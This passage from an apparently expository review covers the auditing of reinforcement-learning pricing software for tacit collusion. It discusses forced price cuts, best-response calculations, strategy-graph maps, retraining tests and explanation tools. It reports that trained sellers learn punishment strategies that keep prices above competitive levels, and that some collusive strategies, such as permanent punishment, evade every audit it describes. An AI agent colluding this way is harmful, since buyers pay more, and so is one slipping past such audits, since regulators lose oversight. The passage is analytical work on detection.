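There is one such equation for each of the 225 situations. A standard way to solve them is:

1. Set all 225 values to zero.
2. In each situation, try all 15 prices and find the highest sum of current profit and the discounted value of the next situation.
3. Replace the old values with these sums, and repeat until the values stop changing.

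At a discount factor of 0.95, each round removes at least 5% of the largest remaining error, so about 270 rounds reduce it to a millionth of its original size. The best response is then to choose the price with the highest estimated value in each situation. Unlike a Q-learning seller, the auditor doesn't need to experiment, because the auditor already knows the rival's policy and the profit formula.

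In the two-price example, seller 2's best response to seller 1 is to charge the low price forever. This is worth 0.3679 ÷ 0.05 = 7.36, compared with 0.3375 ÷ 0.05 = 6.75 if both keep charging the high price. Seller 2 therefore gains 9%, even though forcing seller 1 to cut its price had made the pair look collusive.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found larger gains among their trained sellers. The best response raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response. Both sellers were doing so in only one of the 1,024 pairs, so by this test the other 1,023 were not in equilibrium.

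Simple undercutting can't produce gains this large. A seller that earned 0.322 a period at a price of 1.78 would average 0.379 after a 17.5% gain. Undercutting would earn it only 0.354, even if its rival stayed at 1.78 forever. To earn more than that, the seller has to get its rival to charge more than 1.78 at least some of the time.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think such opportunities survive because sellers visit fewer and fewer situations as random experimentation fades toward the end of training. The rest of each seller's Q-table reflects its starting values or a handful of trials. On this account, prices stay high because the sellers have stopped trying profitable alternatives.

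Calvano and colleagues estimated that random choices alone would update each entry about 20 times in their experiment, reducing the weight on its starting value to 3%. But most of those updates came early, when the rival was also choosing mostly at random, so the seller would have learned little from them about how the rival's final policy responds.

### What remains of the original claim

The forced-deviation test covered short price cuts, and its result has held up. Calvano and colleagues found a similar pattern when a cut lasted five periods. A large gain from an elaborate plan doesn't contradict these results.

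Their claims about equilibrium are harder to reconcile with the new results. They reported that about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium, at least in the situations that arose in normal play, and that sellers in those situations lost only 0.2% on average by not playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret this figure as the gain from changing one price and then returning to the learned policy. If that interpretation is right, both sets of results can be correct. Across all 225 situations, the average loss was 1.8%, and gains of that size in every period would add up to 0.018 ÷ 0.05 = 36%.

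But Calvano and colleagues also concluded that even a very smart opponent could do little to exploit the trained sellers. The best-response calculation contradicts this, at least for the sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained.

Differences in training explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods and moved the sellers to a random situation every 10,000 periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited until the policies were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best response fell to 10.4%, and the one-period cut was unprofitable in all five. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the results suggest that longer training removes some of the opportunities to gain.

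In practice, competitors seldom have the information needed to calculate the best response. A seller would have to know its rival's entire policy, and the rival would have to leave that policy unchanged. High prices may therefore last if the price cuts that competitors are likely to try are unprofitable.

Forcing a price cut shows whether an obvious deviation is profitable, while computing the best response shows whether any deviation is. I would accept the forced cut as evidence that a rival's reactions help to discourage simple price cuts, but I wouldn't call the prices an equilibrium without checking the best response.

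### Pairing sellers with strangers

If a seller has learned a collusive strategy of its own, it should be able to use it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by matching frozen sellers from different training runs. In 2,000 random matches, the average collusion index by price fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of matches ended below the competitive price. The index was only slightly higher, at 0.138, when the matched sellers had settled on the same price with their old partners. Besides a shared price, the sellers evidently needed compatible responses to every other price on the way there.

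Calvano and colleagues had found much the same when they swapped the sellers' partners but let the sellers keep learning. Their profit-based index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The two falls are closer than they look, because a steady common price that scores 0.134 on a price-based index scores about 0.22 on a profit-based one.

With learning switched on, the sellers' profits rose again, to somewhat below their earlier level, in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. This faster recovery is poor evidence that the sellers brought a useful strategy from their first partnership. The original training was slow largely because the sellers were still choosing many prices at random, and they had stopped doing so in the new pairs.

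If a seller trains its software in simulation, a policy that colludes with its training partner may compete when it first meets a real rival, and then learn to collude again. Relearning took tens of thousands of periods in these experiments, and 10,000 periods would last more than a year at one price change an hour.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also suggest that regulators could weaken collusion by disrupting established pairings through new entrants, rotation or retraining. Calvano and colleagues had already simulated a market that an extra seller entered and left at random. Their profit-based index fell below 0.60, and a sizable share of price cuts became profitable. But prices remained well above the competitive level, so such disruption would reduce the harm to buyers without removing it.

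### A faster algorithm gives weaker results

Q-learning updates one table entry at a time, but commercial software could use a more modern method. Frick tested soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to estimate the value of each price and to choose prices from a continuous range. Each experience also changes its estimates for similar prices. The method learns where to experiment, so it can try more prices in situations where the best price is less certain.

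Frick trained 100 pairs of sellers for 50,000 periods, froze their policies and forced a one-period price cut on each seller in turn. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. In these cases the rival typically punished the cut for one period, and then prices gradually recovered.

This is far below the 92% and 95% found for Q-learning, and prices were also lower. The average collusion index by profit was about 0.30, and runs ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Sellers that chose prices at random from the permitted range would have scored about 0.40, so a moderate score is weak evidence that a seller has learned anything collusive.

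An unprofitable price cut can wrongly suggest collusion when prices are low. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of forced cuts were already unprofitable. No seller gains by undercutting at the competitive price, whether or not its rival would punish it. An auditor should therefore treat an unprofitable cut as a sign of collusion only where prices are also well above the competitive level.

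Most of the profitable cuts gained very little, typically hundredths of a percent. This is partly because Frick averaged the gain over 100 periods, so a cut that raised profit by 3% for one period and had no later effect would count as a gain of 0.03%. The small size of the gains may still matter in practice, because a seller learning from noisy sales data could easily miss them.

Frick also tested longer cuts. Of the cuts that were unprofitable for one period, 83% were still unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five. In roughly 30% of the original tests, then, neither the short nor the long cut was profitable. A search for the best response could lower this share further, as it did drastically for Q-learning.

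## Mapping and retraining frozen pricing policies

Forcing a price cut reveals one path through a pair of frozen policies. An auditor who can query both policies for their prices in every situation can map all the paths without any training data. Eschenbaum and Meylahn proposed such an audit in August 2026. They call the map a strategy graph, and their measurements of it don't require estimates of costs or demand.

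### A map with nine states

Suppose the standard test market allows only three prices: the competitive price of 1.473 (low), the monopoly price of 1.925 (high) and the midpoint between them, 1.699 (middle). Each seller's policy sets a price based on last period's two prices, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible states. For each state, the auditor looks up the price each policy would set. Those two prices form the next state, and the auditor draws an arrow to it. Every state has exactly one arrow leaving it, so following the arrows always leads to an attractor, which is a price pair or a cycle of pairs that repeats forever.

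If both sellers charge the low price whatever happened before, all nine arrows lead to low–low, including the one from low–low to itself.

Now suppose both sellers charge the high price if last period's prices were both high or both low, and otherwise charge the low price. High–high leads back to itself, low–low leads to high–high, and the other seven states lead to low–low. If one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one. A cut to the middle price gains the most, raising the seller's profit from 0.3375 to 0.4100 for one period, but the punishment in the next period costs it 0.1146. With a discount factor above about 0.63, the cut is unprofitable and the two policies form an equilibrium.

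Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure the difference between such graphs in several ways, of which three matter most:

- **Maximum betweenness.** For each state outside the attractor, count the states whose path to the attractor passes through it, including the state itself. The highest count is the maximum betweenness.
- **Attractor in-degree.** Count the arrows that lead directly into the attractor, including its own. If the attractor is a cycle, take the average over the states in it.
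- **Average path length.** Count the steps from each state to the attractor, with zero for the attractor itself, and take the average.

| Measure | Always charge the low price | Punish for one period |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 |
| Attractor in-degree | 9 | 2 |
| Average path length | 8 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.89 | (1 + 7 × 2) ÷ 9 ≈ 1.67 |

Punishment lengthens the paths that prices take back to the high level. It also creates a bottleneck if most paths pass through the same punishment state.

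### The 101 equilibria of the three-price market

The three-price market is small enough to list every equilibrium. Eschenbaum and Meylahn count 101 across different discount factors and group them by the price at the main attractor, meaning the attractor reached from the most states. The table gives the average of each measure.

| Price at the main attractor | Equilibria | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree | Average path length | Number of attractors |
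|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 1.00 | 6.75 | 0.85 | 2.21 |
| Middle | 48 | 5.33 | 4.33 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| High | 25 | 7.52 | 2.48 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

Maximum betweenness separates the first group perfectly. It is 1 in all 28 low-price equilibria and at least 3 in all the others.

But 27 of those 28 equilibria contain collusive strategies that punish a price cut forever. In a simple case, two sellers that both start at the high price stay there, while the other eight states lead to both sellers charging the low price indefinitely. The measures cover only the main attractor, here the low price, and the states that lead to it, so they miss the high price.

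The perfect separation is therefore mostly between collusion that forgives and collusion that doesn't, since only one of the 101 equilibria is competitive throughout. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured the graph around the highest-priced attractor instead, the correlation between maximum betweenness and the collusion index by profit fell from 0.94 to almost zero. (A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means there is none.)

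### Testing the map on 1,800 learned pairs

Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers for a million periods each, with 15 prices to choose from. They varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.95 to get both competitive and collusive outcomes, because no pair trained at 0.95 ended up earning competitive profits. The average index rose from 0.20 at the lowest discount factor to 0.65 at the highest.

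They repeated the test with decentralised Q-learning, a variant that updates its policy only after long batches of periods. Collusion collapsed when they re-matched sellers from different training runs, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had also found. The table shows how each measure correlates with the profit index.

| Policies tested | Pairs | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree | Average path length |
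|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, all discount factors | 1,800 | +0.67 | −0.67 | +0.57 |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.95 only | 500 | +0.73 | −0.56 | +0.24 |
| Decentralised Q-learning, five prices | 600 | +0.66 | −0.41 | +0.55 |
| Original and re-matched pairs together | 1,000 | +0.69 | −0.60 | +0.18 |
| Re-matched pairs only | 500 | +0.06 | −0.46 | +0.21 |

These measures give strong main results even though they ignore prices. Among pairs trained at 0.95 whose index was above 0.8, the median betweenness was 223 out of a possible 224, so a single state typically lay on the path from almost every other state. The measures' inability to detect permanent punishment mattered little here, because in 97.7% of runs the prices the sellers had actually reached led to the main attractor.

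Still, a correlation of 0.67 accounts for only about 45% of the variation in the index, so judgments about any one pair could easily be wrong. The re-matched pairs had an average index of only 0.14, but their betweenness averaged 89 out of 224. Sellers can evidently bring bottlenecks from their old partnerships even when the new one doesn't collude. It would help to measure the bottlenecks that random policies produce, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for the return after a price cut.

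### What the map misses

Two programs that always charge the monopoly price have the same unlabelled graph as two that always charge the competitive price, with all nine arrows leading to one state. This matters because Q-learning can reach high prices without learning to punish. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that a collusive price can persist under what it calls naive collusion, which involves no punishment. In one of its results, each seller's table starts at zero, and the entry for undercutting the collusive price stays at zero.

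Competitive sellers can also look partly collusive. Suppose each seller charges whatever would have earned it the most against its rival's last price. In the three-price market, the best reply to the high price is the middle one, and the best reply to the middle or low price is the low one. Prices always end at low–low but can take two steps to get there. Maximum betweenness is 3, attractor in-degree is 4 and average path length is 1.44. All three values fall within the range for equilibria that settle on the middle price.

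Eschenbaum and Meylahn present the graph as a way to choose cases for closer study and don't offer a general cut-off between competition and collusion. They point out that a bottleneck may reflect an operational constraint or an arbitrary response in a state that rarely occurred in training.

An auditor who has asked for every price could keep the prices on the map. *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), an anonymous technical disclosure, scores each attractor by where its average price falls between the competitive and monopoly levels, then weights the score by the share of states that lead to that attractor. Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe a similar audit in Zhou (2026), which also studies ways to remove high-priced attractors.

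Adding prices would expose the two programs that always charge the monopoly price, but the auditor would again need to know the competitive level. A score weighted by the number of states would still mostly miss permanent punishment. If only the high–high state led to the high price, it would get one-ninth of the weight, or 1/225 with 15 prices, even if the market never left it. The auditor should therefore also check which attractor the market is at now.

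The method assumes that policies are fixed and always set the same price in the same state. If a seller randomises, a state can lead to several others with different probabilities. If it keeps learning, the transitions between states can change after the auditor has mapped them. The auditor also has to verify that the policy it tested is the one that sets prices in the market.

### How many questions the auditor has to ask

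With *m* prices, *n* sellers and a memory of *l* periods, there are *m*^(*n* × *l*) states. Even with only 15 prices, this total grows quickly with the number of sellers and the length of memory.

| Sellers | Periods remembered | States |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15² = 225 |
| 2 | 2 | 15⁴ = 50,625 |
| 3 | 2 | 15⁶ = 11,390,625 |

A program that answered 1,000 questions a second would finish the last case in just over three hours. But with 100 prices instead of 15, there would be a trillion states, and the same program would need about 32 years. Commercial software may also use stock levels, the time of day and many other inputs.

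Eschenbaum and Meylahn note that a learning algorithm would struggle with so many states too, and would probably use a simpler description of the market. An auditor could map that description instead, if the seller disclosed it. Sampling states at random would also reduce the work, but could miss the paths that reveal a bottleneck. With two sellers and 15 prices, the auditor could also reduce the work by starting from the current prices and following the 28 paths that begin when one seller changes its price. This would show how the market reacts to every one-period change by a single seller, but not to plans that span several periods.

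### Sellers that punish themselves

A regulator might hope to avoid all this by checking which data the software uses. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington suggested that in a simple market like the standard one, the law should prohibit pricing algorithms that base prices on a rival's past prices, since a seller can't retaliate against a price cut it can't see.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) tested this idea on Q-learning sellers that could see only their own last price. Each seller chose from five prices, and the sellers' products were closer substitutes than in the standard market. Over 100 simulations, prices and profits ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

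Courthoud then forced one seller to cut its price. The rival couldn't see the cut, so it didn't react. But the seller that had made the cut had learned to punish itself by lowering its price even further and earning less for a couple of periods before returning to the high price.

Suppose μ in the standard market is 0.05 instead of 0.25, which makes the products much closer substitutes. The competitive price is then about 1.10 and the monopoly price about 1.89. Each seller earns 0.42 per period at the monopoly price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.70 earns 0.68 in that period, but if its policy then makes it charge 1.10, it earns 0.10 in the next. Compared with earning 0.42 in both periods, it gains 0.26 and then loses 0.32, so the cut looks like a mistake.

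The seller's real mistake is the punishment, because the rival never reacts and the seller could earn 0.68 in every period by charging 1.70. To discover this, it would have to cut its price and then depart from its policy again in the next period. Courthoud argues that late in training, sellers effectively test only one departure at a time. For example, a seller that chooses randomly among five prices 2% of the time will randomly pick a particular price twice in a row only about once in 62,500 periods.

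Self-punishment also requires a price low enough to reduce the seller's own profit. In the original standard market, a seller charging even the lowest of the 15 prices, 1.43, would earn 0.347 against a rival charging the monopoly price, which is more than the 0.3375 it would earn by charging the monopoly price too.

The sellers in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) also saw only their own last price, and reached high profits mainly in markets where costs were high. Some of the available prices in those markets were below cost, which may have made self-punishment possible. A policy that ignores the rival's price needs less adjustment when the rival changes, and the collusion index barely moved when Eschenbaum and colleagues re-matched these sellers with rivals they had not trained against.

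Whether this counts as collusion is debatable. Courthoud points out that it fits Harrington's definition, under which firms collude if their strategies reward them for keeping to a high price and punish them for leaving it. But it also fits what Calvano and colleagues call spurious collusion. If neither policy responds to the other seller's price, each seller does best by maximising its profit in every period, and only competitive prices are stable. Spurious collusion seems the more accurate description, because each seller is missing an easy profit. The difference hardly matters to buyers. A regulator who had checked only the inputs would have cleared both sellers.

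### Ignoring rivals when estimating demand

Sellers can reach high prices without seeing their rivals' prices even if they don't punish anyone, themselves included. Suppose a seller's sales are

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

and neither seller has any costs. The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08. A seller that ignores its rival estimates demand from its own prices and sales alone. If the two prices happen to move together, a price rise of 1 appears to cost the seller only 0.6 units of sales, because the rival's price rise wins back 0.4. The seller concludes that its best price is 2.5 ÷ (2 × 0.6) = 2.08, exactly the collusive price.

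The error disappears if the sellers keep experimenting independently. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, prove that such sellers reach competitive prices if their experiments don't fade. If the experiments fade, prices can settle anywhere in a range. In three simulations with identical settings, one pair of sellers ended near the competitive price, another near the collusive price and the third in between. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which sellers that ignore their rivals' prices end up charging more than the competitive price.

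Wu and Zeevi doubt that sellers would choose to ignore a rival's price in order to raise their own. In their model, a seller earns more by taking account of its rival's price, whatever the rival does, and prices become competitive if both sellers do so. A ban on using rivals' prices could therefore backfire for software that estimates demand, because ignoring those prices sometimes leads to high prices.

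### Retraining one seller

Courthoud's second proposal tests what the policies do instead of what they observe. If a seller is clever enough to learn to collude, it may also be clever enough to learn to exploit a rival that colludes. The test works like this:

1. Train two sellers until their policies stop changing.
2. Freeze one of them.
3. Reset the other's probability of experimenting to 100%, and let it learn again until its policy stops changing.
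4. Compare its profit with what it earned before.

Retraining consistently raised profits, both for sellers that could see each other's prices and for those that couldn't. As a control, Courthoud retrained a seller against a rival that always charged the competitive price, and the retrained seller found nothing better than the competitive price. Courthoud concluded that a profitable change of strategy is a sign of collusion.

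The control is too easy, because by definition no seller can gain by changing its price when its rival always charges the competitive price. A harder test is a competitive rival that reacts, such as the fast software that always charges the best reply to a slower seller's price. The slower seller then earns 6% more by charging about 1.64 than by charging the competitive price. Retraining against a frozen copy of this software would find that gain, even though the software only maximises its current profit and prices start at the competitive level.

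The direction of the price change isn't a reliable sign of collusion either. In this example the retrained seller raises its price, whereas a seller exploiting a collusive rival might be expected to lower it. But a policy that reacts to its rival's price can let that rival gain by charging more as well as by charging less. According to Courthoud's summary of *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, retrained strategies are usually more competitive, "but not always".

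Retraining also can't detect collusion that is an equilibrium. In the nine-state example with one period of punishment, if both sellers are patient, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so retraining would find no more profitable policy. The same is true of all 101 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn list, at the discount factors that support them. Courthoud's test works on Q-learning sellers because they seldom learn equilibrium strategies. Better algorithms might make fewer mistakes for retraining to exploit.

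### Retraining on past data

Courthoud accepts that a regulator can't realistically make a company retrain its software in a live market, where every experiment costs money and every rival would have to stop learning. He therefore tried a version that uses only one seller's records. For each state and each price the seller tried in it, the auditor takes the most recent profit and the state that followed. The auditor then builds a model of the market from these records and calculates the most profitable policy in it.

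Unlike a calculation of calibrated regret, this version takes account of how rivals respond, because Courthoud's model includes the rival's next price.

The results were weaker than with full retraining. The new policy charged more competitive prices in both cases. For sellers that saw only their own prices, it also seemed to raise profits, but the results were noisy. For sellers that saw both prices, profits weren't significantly higher. Courthoud suspected that the policy had fitted quirks of the data. The lack of a significant profit increase is a serious weakness, since higher profit was supposed to be the evidence of collusion and this case is the closest to the original experiment.

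Old records are probably part of the problem. As experiments become rarer, a seller may not have tried a particular price in a particular state for a long time, and its rival's policy may have changed since then. Using more observations for each price would reduce the noise but also bring in older, less relevant data.

### What a single attractor implies

Strategy graphs also bear on the dispute over whether Q-learning sellers punish each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 914 of their 1,024 trained pairs, all 225 states led to the same attractor. They treat this as their key evidence that punishment doesn't explain why prices return to their old level after a cut.

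But in all 25 equilibria that settle on the high price in the three-price market, every state also leads to a single attractor. Sellers in these equilibria must punish price cuts, because otherwise a seller would gain by undercutting. A single attractor is therefore not evidence against effective punishment.

Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium can punish price rises, and the three-price market also provides an example. In this equilibrium both firms settle on the middle price, and every state other than middle–middle and low–low leads to low–low, so raising a price to the high level triggers the same punishment as cutting it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishment rule may react to any departure, and they base their argument on several tests together.

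A single attractor also does not show that sellers collude, since Eschenbaum and Meylahn's Q-learning pairs with low discount factors priced competitively and averaged 1.1 attractors. A single attractor does seem to indicate that the two policies were trained together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's trained pairs averaged 1.13 attractors, compared with 3.39 for pairs of random tables. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's re-matched pairs averaged 2.4.

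Even pricing algorithms trained together may not return to their original price after a disturbance. Eschenbaum and colleagues compared two trained pairs that had settled on the same high price. One pair returned to that price from every state, but some disturbances left the other pair's prices permanently at a different level.

### Two readings of an exploitable policy

Courthoud found that retraining raised profit, and interprets the gain as a sign that the sellers had been colluding. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found essentially the same thing, with an exact best response that raised profit by 17.5% on average, but they drew almost the opposite conclusion. They interpret the gain as evidence that the sellers' punishments don't deter price cuts.

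Both can be right about the same pair, because a policy can deter simple price cuts and still fail against a rival that plans several steps ahead. Whether this counts as collusion depends on whether the definition requires punishment that deters the best available plan or only the plans sellers are likely to try.

Exploitability alone can't show that any punishment exists. In the example where both sellers ignored each other and charged 2.08, neither had ever punished the other, yet retraining one against the other would lead it to charge 1.67 and earn about 7% more.

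The strategy graph and retraining detect different things, so an auditor would learn more by using both along with the price level.

| Policies | Prices | Strategy graph | Retraining one seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always charge the competitive price | Competitive | Looks competitive | No gain |
| Both always charge the monopoly price | High | Looks competitive | Gain |
| Both punish for one period, then forgive | High | Looks collusive | No gain if sellers are patient |
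| Both punish forever | High | Looks competitive | No gain if sellers are patient |
| Typical trained Q-learning pair | High | Usually looks collusive | Gain |

Permanent punishment is the most troubling case, because neither audit detects it and the collusive prices could last indefinitely. An auditor could find it by forcing a price cut and checking whether prices recover, but in a live market that test would also end the collusion.

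## Explaining the prices of neural-network sellers

A Q-learning seller's policy is a list with one price for each of 225 situations. Newer learning software often replaces the list with a neural network, which calculates a price from its inputs. The network multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and repeats this over several layers. An auditor can still obtain the network's price for any situation, but it is harder to describe the overall strategy.

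In his talk *Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, Calzolari, one of the economists behind the 2020 Q-learning experiment, argues for explainability in competition policy. If prices are high only because the software has failed to learn to compete, he says, "we can go home". Finding out requires looking inside the software. But when he plotted a learned strategy as a network diagram, he found it "not too informative" and went back to forcing price cuts.

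### Why the weights don't show the strategy

A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the same values as a Q-table. But a Q-learning step changes one entry in the table, while a training step in a network adjusts thousands of weights at once. Most of these weights affect the price in many situations, so no single weight represents a rule such as "if the rival cuts its price, charge 1.47".

Querying the network about every situation is impractical, because the number of situations grows exponentially with the length of the memory, as it does for Q-learning. With two sellers, 15 prices and a memory of eight periods, there are 15¹⁶ situations.

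### A network designed to be readable

Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, revised in May 2026, avoids this problem by restricting what the network sees. Instead of eight periods of raw prices, it receives a summary with four parts:

- the seller's own price, in one of five bands
- the rival's price, in one of five bands
- the rival's latest movement: a sharp drop, mild drop, hold, mild rise or sharp rise
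- how long that movement has lasted: up to two periods, three or four, or longer

There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 375 states. In each one, the seller chooses one of six moves, which set its next price relative to the rival's current price: four, three or one steps below it, equal to it, or one or three steps above it. A step is about 0.079. The network has about 65,000 weights, but an auditor can ignore them and list the network's preferred move in each state.

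Even this list needs to be read with care, because at least 80 of the 375 states can never occur under Banerjee's definitions. For example, a sharp drop that ends in the top price band would have to start above the highest available price. The network still produces a move for these states, although none appeared in its training.

Banerjee trained 100 pairs of these sellers in the standard test market. With their policies frozen, the sellers charged 1.646 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.473. The collusion index by price is 0.38. If both sellers always charged 1.646, the index by profit would be about 0.57.

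### Following a rival or punishing it

Banerjee moved the rival's price up or down by two or three steps and held it there for five periods to see how the sellers responded. The table compares their average responses with those calculated for a seller that maximises only its current profit and faces a rival whose price starts at 1.646.

| Change in the rival's price | Learned response | Response that maximises current profit |
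|---|---|---|
| Up 0.157 | +0.099 | +0.067 |
| Up 0.236 | +0.066 | +0.098 |
| Down 0.157 | −0.057 | −0.068 |
| Down 0.236 | −0.074 | −0.101 |

Banerjee concludes that the sellers punish price cuts and accommodate price rises, as human colluders are expected to. The Q-learning sellers that Epivent and Lambin studied, by contrast, started price wars after price rises as well as price cuts.

The directions of these responses are weak evidence of collusion, because a purely competitive seller responds in the same directions. The learned responses to price cuts are slightly smaller than the competitive ones. A seller punishing its rival should also charge less than the price that would earn it the most that period. After the smaller cut, the rival charges about 1.49 and the seller charges about 1.59, which is above the seller's most profitable price of 1.48.

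Sellers also follow their rival's price partly because of the design. Every move is relative to the rival's current price, so a seller that always chose "match" would copy any change in full. A seller that chose its moves at random would also do so on average, apart from small effects at the ends of the price range. The test therefore needs a control with untrained networks, like the random tables that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used for Q-learning.

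Banerjee's forced-deviation test is better evidence. It starts both sellers at the same high price, between 1.71 and 1.94, and makes one of them cut its price by three steps. On average over 800 cuts, the seller that cut gained 0.042 in the first period and lost a discounted 0.288 afterwards. The rival's reactions clearly made the cut unprofitable. But the starting prices were above the average the sellers normally settled on, and the built-in following may account for part of the loss.

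Banerjee then checked the explanation by changing the market. If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, protecting sellers from it should lower prices. In the modified market, an intermediary collects buyers' commitments and offers them to a seller that cuts its price far enough. That seller gets half the market's demand at a fixed price for five periods. Sellers trained in this market charged 1.565, which is 47% of the way from 1.646 down to the competitive price.

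The readable states help show what changed. When both prices were high and the rival held steady, the preferred move was a price cut in 18% of cases in the original market and 47% in the modified one. Few of these sellers took up the commitments in the final runs, so the lower prices came mainly from a different learned policy.

This still doesn't isolate the effect of retaliation. In the modified market, a forced cut raised the seller's later profit by 0.414, so the commitments rewarded the seller for cutting as well as protecting it from losses. That reward could lower prices even if nobody had been retaliating. Commitments that lasted only one period left prices at about 1.656, so a brief reward wasn't enough.

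### Response surfaces in ordinary networks

Results from a simplified learner may not hold for a network that takes prices directly as input. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, trained such networks in a simulated airline market. Two airlines sell a fixed number of seats over 20 periods, and each network receives the last two prices, the remaining seats and the time. The seat limit raises the competitive price to 1.693, while the monopoly price is still 1.925.

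Friedrich and colleagues tested two methods, DQN and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO directly adjusts the probability of choosing each price. With both methods, sellers first learned to compete, then gradually raised their prices together. On a profit-based collusion index that gives lower scores to uneven outcomes, DQN sellers averaged 0.23 and PPO sellers 0.43.

Friedrich and colleagues drew response surfaces to see what the DQN sellers had learned. They fixed the time and the number of seats left, recorded the price the network chose for every pair of last-period prices, and plotted the chosen prices as heights on a grid. The surfaces of a competitive seller and a punishing one should differ in shape, and repeating the plot for other times shows how the strategy changes before departure.

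The surfaces, averaged over 100 pairs, show sellers lowering their prices after a rival's cut. A seller that had cut its own price raised it again in the middle of the selling period but lowered it further near the start and end. If both sellers started near the competitive price, their responses would raise their prices to about 1.81, halfway to the monopoly price.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the sellers know how to compete and "choose to collude". Their test, which forced one seller to cut its price, supports this only weakly. The rival barely reacted and lost 0.2% of its profit, and the seller that made the cut broke even on it. As in Banerjee's test, a lower price in response wouldn't distinguish collusion from competition, because a competitive seller would also respond to a cut by charging less.

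The timing is more suggestive, because both sellers cut their prices as departure approached, when little time was left to retaliate. But they would also have had unsold seats by then, which is a separate reason to cut prices. The price path was also flatter without the seat limit.

Each surface also covers only a tiny part of the policy, because prices, seats and time can combine in about 350 billion ways, although most would never arise. Averaging over 100 pairs can hide sellers with quite different strategies, a criticism den Boer and colleagues also made of the original Q-learning results.

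Banerjee's clearest result, that price cuts are unprofitable, doesn't seem to hold consistently in other studies. A cut broke even in the airline market, and most cuts were profitable in Frick's tests of another neural-network method. The markets and learning methods also differ, so the readable design may not explain the different results. One test would be to train an ordinary network in Banerjee's market and compare the prices it sets for many raw histories that fall within the same state, out of the 375. If those prices varied widely, the state summary would be omitting something that affects the price.

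### When the strategy is a cycle

A response surface treats each price as a response to the current situation, but some strategies make sense only over several periods. In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) trained groups of three or five DQN or PPO sellers in a market where the competitive price was 1.01 and the monopoly price was 1.50. Prices moved in repeating cycles and averaged above the monopoly price. Hiding rivals' prices from the sellers made little difference.

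In one version of the market, buyers always chose the cheapest seller. At one point in the cycle, two sellers charged 2.00 and earned nothing, while the third charged about 1.50 and served everyone. A price of 2.00 would look like a mistake if explained on its own, but over the whole cycle it could be part of the sellers taking turns to serve the buyers.

Schlechtinger and colleagues say the cycles could indicate collaboration. But they didn't force price cuts or calculate best responses, so it's unclear whether a seller would have earned more by not waiting its turn.

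### Dividing a price among its inputs

General-purpose explanation tools are meant to work on any network, including those not designed to be readable. The simplest form of feature attribution uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input rises very slightly. If a seller adds 0.4 cents to its price when its rival adds 1 cent, the gradient is 0.4. A DQN chooses from a fixed list of prices, so its price moves in jumps. An analyst would therefore usually take gradients of the values the DQN assigns to those prices.

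Shapley values, which come from game theory, compare larger changes. The analyst starts with all the inputs hidden and reveals them one at a time. While an input is hidden, the analyst replaces it with values from a set of comparison data and averages the resulting prices. An input's Shapley value is the average change in price when it is revealed, over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

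Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs revealed before input *i*, and v(S) is the average price when only the inputs in *S* have their actual values.

Suppose a seller charges 1.92 if its own last price and its rival's were both at least 1.70, and 1.47 otherwise. Both prices are now high, but in the comparison data each is high half the time, independently of the other. The seller's average price over those data is 1.5825. Knowing that one input is high raises the average to 1.695, and knowing that both are high raises it to 1.92. Each input's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, (0.1125 + 0.225) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.169, and the two values add up to the difference between 1.92 and 1.5825.

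Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so analysts normally use an approximation called SHAP. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) proposes a faster approximation that can also follow a policy as it changes, which would matter for software that keeps learning in the market.

### A threat that attribution misses

A simpler seller looks only at its rival's last price. It charges 1.92 if that price was at least 1.70, and 1.47 otherwise, which is a plain threat to punish price cuts. For comparison, a competitive seller in the standard market always charges whatever would have earned it the most against its rival's last price.

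| When the rival charges 1.92 | Threatening seller | Competitive seller |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's own price | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0.36 |
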